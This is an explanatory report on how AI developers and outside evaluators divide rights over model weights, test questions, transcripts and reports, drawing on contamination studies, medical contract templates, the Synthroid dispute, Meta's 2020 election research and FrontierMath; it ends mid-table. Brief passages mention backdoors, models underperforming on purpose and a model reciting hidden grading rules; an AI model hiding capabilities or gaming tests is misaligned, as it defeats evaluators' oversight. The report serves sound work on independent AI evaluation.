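# Agreeing in advance who controls model weights and evaluation data in AI testing

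## What has to be settled before a test begins

Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often let outside evaluators test a model before its release. An evaluator may be a non-profit research group, a firm, a university team, or a state body such as the UK AI Security Institute. Some tests look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone break into a computer network. Others check a developer's claims about its safeguards, or measure how well the model does mathematics. Developers use the results to argue that a model is safe to release, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice expects its signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not specify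 what "appropriate" means in practice.

The developer's model weights and the evaluator's test data each lose value if the other side gets them. The two sides therefore have to agree, before the test begins, on what each may hold, use and publish.

### The materials

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model. Anyone with a usable copy can run the model and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and gives both commercial and national security reasons for guarding the weights.

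A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights from one moment in training. Developers keep many checkpoints, along with variants such as a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. The agreement has to name the version under test. Otherwise, the evaluator cannot tell whether its findings apply to the product customers use. A developer could even let evaluators test one version and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would distinguish it from the others without disclosing how the company built it.

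The evaluator holds the evaluation data: the questions, answer keys, tasks and scoring code. Most of its value depends on the developer not having seen it. Some of it is also hazardous, since a serious test of cyberattack skills contains material that could be used in an attack. Evaluators have reason to guard their methods too. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars detected the official test from signs such as steering-wheel position and speed, and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer would hardly need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

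The test also produces transcripts and a report. A transcript records one run, including the evaluator's question and the model's output. The report is the evaluator's written account of what it found. The evaluator runs the test to produce this report, but it may contain the developer's trade secrets, a description of a weak safeguard, or other unfavorable findings.

### Contamination

Test questions lose their worth once they enter a model's training data, because the model may then repeat a remembered answer. This is contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of it: the training data may contain exact copies of test items, items with the same meaning in other words, or different items from the same source, such as the other half of a benchmark split at random. Write D for the test set, f_con for the contaminated model and f_clean for a model trained without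 the offending material. The usual result is

Perf(f_con, D) > Perf(f_clean, D).

An evaluator observes only the left-hand figure. It has no clean twin of the model to compare.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, of 34 million to 344 million parameters, on text mixed with between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near zero with ten copies or fewer, then jumped to the ceiling at around a hundred. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell to roughly zero, the same as for uncontaminated models. The models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics. These thresholds do not carry over to commercial models, which are vastly larger. Within the experiment, larger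 models gained more from the same number of copies, while further training on fresh text weakened the effect.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides newer evidence on released models. The researchers gave questions from 20 benchmarks to four public base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) and let each model keep writing after it had answered. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out other questions from the same test sets, with the reference answers, though none of this was in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in one case including a typing error from the original. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points.

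That correction is harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked items unaided. The benchmarks are also public, so the finding is not evidence that a developer has trained on questions an evaluator sent in confidence. A second result in the same work is closer to that concern. On command-line tasks with hidden grading rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stated such rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these cases, and nobody has established how the rules reached the model.

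Evaluators respond by keeping some test items in a holdout set that the developer never sees, which they can use to check the score the developer reports. But the evaluator still has to give those items to the model.

### Who exposes what to whom

Most outside tests run over an API, which lets the evaluator's programs send questions to a model on the developer's computers and receive the answers. The weights stay on those computers, and the questions arrive there in plain text.

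The developer can promise not to log the test questions, and some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention". Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether that option covers outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify that a developer keeps to it. Because of this doubt, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and kept the fully private one away from commercial APIs. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Blind Evals* that questions could accidentally end up in later training even under a contract and with logging switched off.

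Alternatively, the developer can hand over the weights so that the evaluator can run the model on its own machines. The developer then learns nothing about the questions, but must rely on the evaluator's security to protect a copy of its most valuable asset. This adds no exposure for open-weight models, which anyone may download, but it rarely happens with closed models. Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a plain copy of a leading model's weights in order to protect a benchmark.

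*TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for private benchmarks, explains that sharing the test questions requires trusting the model's owner, while sharing the weights requires trusting the dataset's owner. The non-profit OpenMined writes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that one side must take on the risk. Secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor that run code on data the machine's operator cannot read, may eventually make this unnecessary, but so far they have reached only the pilot stage.

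Bucknall and colleagues give the problem an exact form. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner M wants to keep from the evaluator E, and R_E the information that E requires from M. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. P_E and R_M describe the opposite direction, and the problem is mutual when

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅.

The first overlap consists of weights, training data and details of the model's design, which evaluators can use and developers hide. The second consists of the evaluator's questions. A developer does not need to read them to have its model tested, but it does need assurance that the evaluator stays within the agreed bounds and handles sensitive material safely. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch what the evaluator does, which means seeing the questions it sends.

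There is also a reasonable case for telling the developer more. After the group now known as METR audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic staff wrote in 2023 that they could have helped the group find worrying behaviour had they known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead tell the evaluator more about the model. The evaluator might waste time rediscovering what the company already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues think independence may be worth the lost time.

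### Transcripts

A transcript is the hardest item to assign because it contains both the evaluator's secrets and the developer's. The question comes from the evaluator's set of unseen test items. The output may include hazardous instructions, a working method for bypassing a safeguard, or the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If the evaluator also recorded the probabilities the model gave to each word, a skilled reader can use them to work out parts of the model's design.

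Separating the questions from the answers in the test record has limited value, because answers tend to restate the question and a reader who sees only one half cannot judge whether the evaluator scored the answer fairly. The conflict gets worse after a bad result. The developer will reasonably want to see exactly where its model failed so that it can fix the fault, but the evaluator can no longer safely reuse the test items in any transcripts it shares.

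Charnock and colleagues discuss the reverse case, in which developers show evaluators the transcripts of their own internal tests. These may name specific pathogens or reveal weak points in the safeguards. Their remedies are redacting sensitive details that are not core to the results, restricting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security, and using non-disclosure agreements. But someone has to decide which details are core to a result, and if the testing agreement does not say who, the party holding the file decides.

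### Five rights inside "control"

Talk of who "controls" the weights or the data runs together five rights, which a contract can give to different parties:

- to own the material, that is, to have legal title to it;
- to hold a copy;
- to use it, whether for testing, for training or for repairing faults;
- to publish it, or findings drawn from it;
- to keep it after the work ends, or to have the other side delete it.

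Suppose a university group writes 300 chemistry questions and runs them over a developer's API. The group owns the questions. The developer has a copy in its server logs but has agreed not to train on it. The group can use the model but doesn't hold the weights. It may publish the overall score immediately, but it may publish the model's answers only after the developer has checked them for hazardous content. The developer must delete its logs within thirty days, while the group keeps the transcripts for two years in case somebody disputes the score. If the contract said only that the group owns the evaluation data, it would settle who owns the questions but leave the other terms open to dispute, including whether the transcripts count as evaluation data.

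An agreement on the right to publish should also distinguish confidentiality review from editorial control. In a confidentiality review, the developer may read the report before publication and ask the evaluator to remove secrets. Editorial control lets the developer decide the report's conclusions, wording and emphasis. A clause that requires the developer's "approval", with no further detail, can turn a confidentiality review into editorial control.

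### Levels of access

How much an evaluator can discover depends on what the developer lets it access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues drew up a taxonomy that separates access to the model, information about the model, and time, and divides model access into three grades. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies as well as models, so in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) they add governance records and interviews with staff to what auditors should have access to.

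| Access | What the developer opens up | What the evaluator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Questions in, answers out; sometimes also earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought, or a switch for the safety filters | Obvious dangerous capabilities and ways round the safeguards; with a helpful-only version, a rough upper limit on what the model can do |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as word probabilities and the responses of safety filters; retraining on the evaluator's own data | More exact estimates from fewer runs; behaviour that ordinary questioning misses |
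| White-box | All activations (the values the model computes on the way to an answer) and gradients (which show how changes inside the model would alter its output); retraining towards a goal the evaluator sets; the filters themselves | Hidden capabilities, backdoors, and signs that a model is underperforming on purpose |
| Documents and staff | Details of training data, internal test reports, governance records, interviews | Whether the company's claims hold and whether it follows its own policies |

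If a model gives the right one-word answer 30% of the time, a black-box evaluator has to estimate that figure by asking repeatedly, while a grey-box evaluator can read the probability directly. The grades of access are not interchangeable, however. Charnock and colleagues note that a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, may be fairly easy to find with white-box access but very hard to find from outside, even for someone who has the complete training data.

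An evaluator can have white-box access without holding a copy of the weights, by working on the model's internals through a special API or on the developer's premises. Bucknall and colleagues object that this protects the developer but not the evaluator, whose test questions still pass through the developer's machines and could be exposed there.

Accounts differ on how often anyone has had such access. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box methods on a closed model. Trask and colleagues wrote in November that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, but that these evaluators tend to have deep relationships with the developer, for example as its employees. If most of them are employees, the two statements are compatible, and neither describes an independent outsider with direct access to the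 weights.

The taxonomy groups its elements into three Access Levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues match these to three standards in the EU Code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods), though this is their own reading and they concede that the text is open to interpretation. The Code is more definite about time, specifying at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. An evaluator with so little time can run the tests it already has but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed.

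### Why the terms come first

Some of these exposures cannot be undone. Once an evaluator has sent questions through an API, it cannot take them back, and a developer that has shared a file cannot be certain that every copy has been destroyed. If the two sides agree on a better clause after testing starts, it protects only what they have not yet shared.

Bargaining power, already uneven, also shifts toward the developer once a test begins. Outside testing is mostly voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can, as Bucknall and colleagues put it, simply walk away. Brundage and colleagues describe custom, confidential contracts that let developers substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment, while evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. An evaluator can decline before work starts, but once it has committed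 staff time and used some of its unseen questions, withdrawing wastes both and probably loses it the next invitation. If release is a week away, a dispute over one paragraph of the report can use up the time meant for testing.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted legal duty to undergo outside evaluation could reverse the imbalance between evaluator and developer and seriously compromise the model's security, because a developer that cannot legally refuse the test has little leverage over how the evaluator handles its weights.

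## How medical and social research settle ownership and publication

Medical and social researchers have long worked with material that belongs to someone else, such as a university's cell line, a hospital's patient records, a company's drug, or Facebook's logs of what its users saw. As in an AI test, the owner has something the researcher needs and may dislike what the researcher finds. Contracts in these fields separate ownership of the material from the right to publish findings based on it, and some of these contracts have failed in well-documented ways.

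### Biological materials

Leslie (1998), in *Material Transfer Agreements*, defines a material transfer agreement as a contract under which an owner passes research materials such as cell lines, plasmids or transgenic animals to an institution that will study them. Negotiating a new contract for each transfer slowed research, so American universities adopted a common text, *The Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (UBMTA, 1995), from the Association of University Technology Managers (AUTM), which keeps the list of signatories. An institution signs the master agreement once. Two signatories then need only a short "implementing letter" for each transfer, naming the material and the laboratories, according to AUTM's *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* page.

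The UBMTA, written in 1995 for biological materials only, assigns ownership according to how closely something is derived from what the provider sent. In the last column below, this report adds its own comparison, the nearest counterpart when a developer gives an evaluator its weights.

| Category | Meaning in the UBMTA | Owner | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original material | The sample that the implementing letter describes | Provider | The checkpoint under test |
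| Progeny | Unmodified descendants, such as cell from cell or virus from virus | Provider | Exact copies of the weights |
| Unmodified derivatives | An unmodified working part or product of the original, such as a purified fraction, or a protein made from the supplied DNA | Provider | One component of the model; possibly its outputs |
| Modifications | Substances the recipient creates that contain the material | Recipient, except for the provider's material inside them | Fine-tuned versions (the same model after further training) |
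| Other substances | Things the recipient creates by using the material that contain none of it | Recipient | Scores and the report; possibly outputs |

The first two rows carry over easily to AI testing. Model outputs are harder because they fit two rows with opposite owners. The UBMTA counts an antibody secreted by a supplied cell line as an unmodified derivative, which belongs to the provider. A model's weights likewise produce its answers, so by this analogy the developer owns every answer and the evaluator may not pass any of them on. But an answer contains no weights, which would put it in the last row, where the recipient owns it and may distribute it without restriction. The biological definitions don't settle which row applies, so a testing contract has to state explicitly who owns the outputs.

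Ownership of a fine-tuned model is harder to divide than ownership of modified biological material. If a laboratory inserts a supplied gene into its own mouse, the provider's part is still identifiable, but fine-tuning can shift every weight in a model slightly, which leaves no part that is purely the developer's or the evaluator's. Some methods instead put the new training into a small add-on file and leave the original weights alone, and an evaluator could sensibly own that file. The analogy is weakest for distillation, in which someone trains a second model to imitate the answers of the first. The UBMTA protects physical descendants of the original material, and the second model contains none of the original weights, so a literal reading would let the recipient own it and give it away. A developer would see that as losing what it wanted to protect, because a model's value lies in what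 it can do, and a copyist can reproduce that without taking any of the weights.

The rest of the UBMTA gives the provider, as owner, tight control over the material but almost none over findings. The recipient may use the material only for teaching and academic research, only in the named scientist's laboratory, and may not transfer it to anyone else in the same institution without written consent. If an outsider asks for a sample, the recipient must refer the request to the provider. The provider has no right to read a manuscript before publication. The agreement "shall not be interpreted to prevent or delay publication", and the scientist need only acknowledge the source.

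Two further clauses protect the recipient's work. If the provider ends the agreement on thirty days' notice without a good reason, such as a breach or an imminent health risk, the recipient can ask for up to a year to complete research in progress. The provider also agrees, where supplies allow, to make the material available to other scientists who want to replicate the results. Equivalent terms in an AI testing contract would prevent a developer from cutting off access because of an unwelcome early result, and would let a second evaluator check the first one's work on the same checkpoint. The UBMTA also covers material that becomes generally available, as model weights do when a developer releases them publicly. The recipient is then bound only by the least restrictive terms on which anyone can get the material.

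### Research data

The two sides in an AI test exchange something closer to data than to cells. The usual American template for data use agreements comes from the Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), whose members in 2021 included 10 federal agencies and 217 research institutions, according to Law Insider's *Data Use Agreement* (2021). Under the current version, from FDP (2024), the provider keeps whatever rights it has in the data, and the recipient may use the data only for the project described in an attachment. Access is limited to "Authorized Persons": the recipient's own staff, students and agents who need the data, and any outside collaborators the parties have named. Anyone else needs the provider's prior written consent.

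The publication clause provides for confidentiality review in the strict sense. The template encourages the recipient to publish, but gives the provider 30 days to read a manuscript, or 10 days for an abstract, to make sure that the data are properly protected. The provider may then ask in writing for a delay of up to 30 more days "as necessary to protect proprietary information". It therefore has at most about two months, and no right to approve the conclusions. FDP (2017) still has the same periods.

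When the project ends, the recipient follows the disposal instructions that both sides wrote into the attachment. LSUHSC's *Data Transfer and Use Agreement*, a near-identical agreement from a Louisiana medical university, states the usual default, which is to return the data or, if the provider prefers, destroy all copies. The FDP template lets the recipient keep one archival copy if the law or the recipient's own policies require it, if disposal is infeasible, or so that others can verify the research. The restrictions apply to that copy for as long as it exists.

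In an AI test run over an API, the evaluator is the provider, because it supplies the questions, and the developer is the recipient. "The project" would be running the questions through the named model and returning the answers. Training on the questions, or showing them to the team that prepares the next model, would fall outside the project and breach the contract, even if no clause mentioned training. The template's optional terms for sensitive health data also require the recipient to report any unauthorised disclosure within five business days. An evaluator would want the same notice if its questions were found in a training set.

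Either party may also state publicly that the arrangement exists and what it is for, provided the statement is accurate and doesn't imply endorsement, so a data provider can't keep its own involvement secret. The group that adapted the FDP template for medical machine learning found it the most widely recognised template of its kind, but many institutions wouldn't accept it without changes, according to Law Insider.

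### Clinical trials

In biology and data sharing, the provider is often another university with little at stake in the result. A drug company that pays for a trial of its own product could lose sales if the results are bad, so clinical trials are the closest medical parallel to an AI developer that lets outsiders test its models.

The best-known dispute concerned Synthroid, the leading brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic thyroid hormone. In 1987 its maker, Flint Laboratories, contracted with Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare Synthroid with three cheaper versions of the drug. The company presumably hoped to show that Synthroid was superior. By the end of 1990 Dong's team had found the four products equivalent for treating patients. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next few years attacking the study's methods.

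Dong submitted the paper to the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), which accepted it and scheduled it for January 1995. Boots then invoked a clause in the 1987 contract that made Dong's data confidential and barred their publication without the company's written consent. Dong withdrew the paper after the university's lawyers told the researchers they would have to defend any lawsuit without the university's help. Meanwhile, company employees published their own account of her data and reached the opposite conclusion. Knoll, a German drug company, bought Boots Pharmaceuticals in 1995 and stopped blocking publication after press coverage and pressure from regulators. The paper appeared in JAMA in April 1997, more than six years after the team had its results.

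Boots could stop Dong from publishing her own results, without needing to own or edit the study, because "confidential" was defined broadly enough to include the findings. The company also held the data and was free to publish its own version of the results. The same thing could happen in AI testing if a contract made "all information obtained in the course of the evaluation" confidential, which a hurried reader might take for routine protection of trade secrets.

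Medical journals could put pressure on sponsors in a way that individual researchers could not. In September 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which includes the editors of JAMA, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its members would not review or publish studies whose terms let a sponsor control the data alone or withhold publication. The editors wanted researchers to have a say in the trial's design, access to the raw data, and control over the analysis and the manuscript. They accepted that a sponsor might read a manuscript for a defined period before publication, such as 30 to 60 days, so that it could file for patent protection. That period is about as long as the review period in data agreements.

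University contracts fell well short of the rule at first. For *A national survey of provisions in clinical-trial agreements* (2002), Schulman, Seils and colleagues interviewed officials at American medical schools between November 2001 and January 2002. For trials run at several sites, the median school reported that only 1% of its agreements guaranteed authors independent access to all the data, according to Duke Health, whose researchers ran the survey. The figure rose to 50% where the school coordinated the whole trial. Most contracts did give investigators the data from their own site, but the Duke team considered this inadequate, since a researcher with data from one site cannot check a result the sponsor calculated from all of them. Similarly, an AI evaluator that sees only its own test runs cannot check the developer's internal results.

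The interviews began two months after the editors' announcement, so these contracts are better read as a record of the problem the editors were trying to fix than as evidence that their rule had failed. According to HealthDay, university lawyers also described feeling "powerless" to change the contracts companies offered, and Kevin Schulman, the lead author, said sponsors were almost in a position to tell universities to take it or leave it.

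For *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (2005), Michelle Mello and colleagues sent a questionnaire to research administrators at 122 American medical schools and received answers from 107. They asked whether each administrator's office would allow specific contract clauses, but did not read the contracts themselves. California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research* reports that 93% would refuse terms that kept researchers from publishing negative results. More than 85% would also refuse to let the sponsor revise the manuscript or decide whether it should appear. But Croasdale (2005), in *Drug trial agreements called into question*, noted that many schools let sponsors influence publication in other ways, and the administrators disagreed about those.

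| Clause in the contract | Would allow | Would refuse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor may write the first draft | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| The sponsor may insert its own statistical analysis | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| The sponsor may bar investigators from sharing data after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

A school could therefore reject every clause like the one in Dong's contract and still let the company write the paper. Formal freedom to publish is worth less if the sponsor chooses the emphasis and nobody else may see the data. Disputes also continued after contracts were signed. Three-quarters of the administrators reported a dispute over payment in the previous year, and California Healthline reports that 17% of schools had disputes over access to data.

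The survey has a weakness, since administrators were describing their own standards and had reason to make them sound firm. Later researchers looked at documents instead. Kasenda and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, examined 647 protocols (the detailed plans for a trial) for trials involving industry that ethics committees had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393, the company had a right to review manuscripts or to disapprove them, and only 39 placed no constraint on publication. Because the count combines review with disapproval, it doesn't show how many companies had a veto. Of the 268 published trials whose protocols set out such an agreement, 197 did not report it in the article.

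These protocols are old, and some predate the editors' rule. Newer evidence is less troubling. *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen and colleagues, 2018) surveyed lead academic authors about 200 industry-funded trials in leading journals. Of the 80 who replied, 9 reported disagreements with the company and 3 reported that the company had delayed publication. This is somewhat reassuring, but the sample included only published trials, so the survey could not find studies that a sponsor had kept out of print altogether.

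### Meta's 2020 election studies

In platform research, unlike in most trials, the company owns the system under study, runs it on its own machines, and can change it during the study. This is also normal in AI testing.

In August 2020 Facebook, now Meta, announced a partnership with outside academics to measure how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes during the American presidential election (Facebook, 2020). Two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and chose its other 15 members. The company promised not to pay the outside researchers or restrict their conclusions. The teams would register their hypotheses and analysis plans before the studies began, so that others could tell if an unwelcome result was left out. Facebook said it could review papers to remove confidential or personal information, but could not approve or reject them.

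Facebook says the academics signed the same contract as other independent researchers who used its data. The public version, Facebook's *Research Data Agreement*, may differ in some details from the one they signed, but it shows what the promise meant in legal terms. Researchers send Facebook their drafts at least 30 days before publication. The company may read them "solely to identify" confidential information or personal data, and researchers have the right to publish when the period ends. Social Science One, the academic body that arranged access to Facebook's data, considered it critical that the company had no right of approval, and thought companies rarely accepted that condition.

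The contract also avoids the problem in Dong's contract. Information counts as confidential only if Facebook marks it as such or identifies it in writing within 30 days, and under a separate clause the researchers are expected to publish their results. Other terms are less generous to the researchers. Either side may end the contract on 30 days' notice, with no extension for unfinished work, and the researchers must return or destroy confidential material whenever the company asks. The company may audit the researchers, but they have no right to audit the company. The general terms also name no third party to decide whether a disputed passage is confidential.

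In practice, the company kept most of its control in places this contract hardly touched. The table sets out who had what.

| Matter | The academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Users' raw data | Did not hold them | Held them |
| Analysis code | Wrote it jointly with Meta's researchers and checked it | Wrote it jointly and ran it on the data |
| Interpretation and text | Final say | Could advise |
| Publication | Could publish any result | Could not block results; could object on privacy or legal grounds |
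| Changes to users' feeds | Could choose among those Meta allowed | Could refuse |
| Costs | Took no money from Meta | Paid for the study |

Most of these details come from Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor whom Meta invited to observe the project. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him at length in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner attended about 350 online meetings and read emails, drafts and governing documents. The academics could have had the raw data by becoming temporary Meta employees, as researchers who work with platforms often do. They declined because they wanted no financial tie to the company, so they had to watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran the analyses.

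The papers confirm the division of powers. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) states that the lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan and controlled the text, and that Meta could not block any result. The experiment reduced 23,377 consenting users' exposure to posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months, and had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes.

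Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner disagreed. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but said the academics had "independence by permission" and did not recommend the project as a model for later collaborations. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* quotes his conclusion that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

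Wagner's interview with Hendrix explains the verdict. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, because another team in the project had a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. However, former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. An outsider who doesn't know what data a company holds can't ask a precise question about it, and a contractual right to request data doesn't solve that problem.

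The other episode concerned the order of publication. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experimental papers first, and they also expected those papers to show the smallest effects. There were innocent reasons for this order, since experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals like them, and the academics agreed to it. But the first four papers, published while at least 13 others were unfinished, led to headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, issued a statement that went further than the findings, and *Science* objected to it. The academics had stopped Meta from releasing this statement before the papers appeared. They had also agreed with Meta that its executives would not see results until a few weeks before publication, but neither safeguard could affect what the company said afterwards.

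A more serious problem emerged in September 2024 with one of the 2023 papers, by Andrew Guess and colleagues. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, their experiment compared Facebook's normal feed, which an algorithm ranks, with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this feed differed from the usual one because Meta had introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election, meant to reduce the spread of false claims of voter fraud. The 2023 paper had not reported these changes. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that began on 3 November.

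For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the newest-first feed, the algorithmic feed contained about 59. For a rough estimate of how much the emergency changes could matter, suppose they caused the entire 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment. Without them, the algorithmic feed would have contained 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78 units, and its advantage would shrink from 41% to 22%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the drop overlapped with only about seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks. Bagchi and colleagues also measured untrustworthiness differently, by news outlet rather than by users whom fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged. They claimed only that the changes may explain a considerable part of the effect.

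*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the original researchers stood by their methods and results. They replied that they had always presented their findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested, and their paper had warned that a different ranking system might have given different results. This is a fair defence against the charge of overclaiming, but readers of the paper still couldn't have known that the ranking system changed partway through. Outsiders still can't fully work out the consequences. A leaked memo from a congressional committee describes 12 of the 63 measures. Jackson, who helped to write the memo, says that Meta gave the committee the full list with dates, but the public has never seen it. The memo does show that Meta withdrew some measures at the end of November and in early December, so the feed probably changed more than once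 during the experiment.

The argument resumed in July 2026, when many of the same academics and Meta researchers published *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), which found that average users saw little content from such sources. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a critique from the University of Technology Sydney, repeated the objection about the emergency measures and added another. The study counted a source as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking system had repeatedly caught it, so anything the system missed counted as trustworthy. Similarly, an AI evaluator that relies on the developer's own classifier to decide which answers are harmful will count any harmful answer the classifier misses as harmless.

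Outsiders could test the paper by Guess and colleagues only because Meta had previously released a separate dataset on links shared on Facebook. Bagchi and colleagues used that dataset under a data agreement but without Meta's involvement or review. Meta has not updated the dataset since 2022. Replication through the official route is also difficult, because Meta's *Policy guide* bars researchers from sharing the data with any third party and requires even a journal that wants to verify a finding to apply to Social Science One for access.

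### What carries over to AI testing

The most useful thing to borrow is a review clause with a stated purpose, a deadline and a default. Under Facebook's contract, the reviewer looks for defined secrets, has a fixed number of days, and cannot stop publication simply by failing to reply. An AI testing agreement can use the same structure but needs shorter periods. Sixty days is tolerable for a journal article that took three years to write, but if the review of a pre-release test took that long, customers would be using the product long before they could read the report. A few days is workable for pre-release tests, with the list of protected secrets agreed beforehand so that nobody spends those days arguing over what counts.

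The dispute over Facebook's feed suggests that an AI testing agreement should name the version under test, require the developer to log every change during the test, and allow the evaluator to publish the log. Medical contracts rarely need a log of this kind because a drug does not change composition during a trial, whereas a developer can replace a checkpoint, adjust a safety filter or rewrite the model's standing instructions overnight. Requiring developers to disclose changes is more realistic than banning changes, because a developer may have good reason to fix a dangerous fault at once, just as Meta had good reason to alter its feed in an emergency.

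Enforcement is harder to transfer to AI testing. Medical editors could change drug companies' behaviour because the companies wanted their trials in respected journals. AI evaluators often publish on their own websites, and developers describe outside tests in their own release documents, so there is usually no editor who can refuse a report because of the contract behind it. Readers have to judge the contract themselves, so they need to see its terms. The articles that Kasenda and colleagues examined suggest that authors will seldom disclose these terms voluntarily, so an evaluator should secure the right to print the review clause in its report.

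These agreements rely on physical assumptions that do not hold for model weights. The UBMTA can confine a cell line to one laboratory because somebody has to grow, freeze and ship the cells. Copying a file of weights leaves no trace on the original, so a developer whose contract requires the evaluator to return or destroy the weights can complain about a theft but is unlikely to notice one. To get the protection a cell line has, the developer has to control the machine on which the evaluator works, which takes engineering as well as a contract.

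The FDP's exception for archival copies is sensible for patient records but hazardous for unseen test questions. A hundred researchers can study the same records without making them less informative, so an archival copy does no harm if the recipient keeps it secure. A copy of the test questions in the developer's archive is the exposure the evaluator was trying to prevent, because one employee who reads it before designing the next round of training can spoil the test without copying anything. The evaluator should keep the archival copy, including the transcripts that support its scores, and the developer should keep none. If the developer needs to check how the evaluator scored an answer, it can inspect a few items that the evaluator has agreed to retire.

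## FrontierMath: a test set owned by one of the companies it tests

OpenAI paid for and owned the questions in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and it held both the questions and most of the answers. In December 2024 it announced a record score on the benchmark. The public did not know until that day that OpenAI was involved in FrontierMath.

### What OpenAI bought

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The problems were new and unpublished, to keep them out of models' training data. Each has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check. A specialist typically needs several hours to solve one, and the models of 2024 solved no more than 2% of the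 set.

Epoch approached several funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI. It described those terms only after the dispute began, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and kept ownership of them, an arrangement Epoch calls typical of commissioned work. The table sets out the terms under the five rights that make up "control". The promise not to train on the problems comes from a separate statement by Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director.

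| Right | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| To own | All 300 problems | None of them |
| To hold a copy | All the problem statements, and the solutions to all but 50 | Everything |
| To use | Promised orally not to train on them | May test any developer's models |
| To publish | Could decide when Epoch named it as the funder | Any test result; the questions and answers only with OpenAI's written permission |
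| To keep or delete | Epoch mentions no term | Epoch mentions no term |

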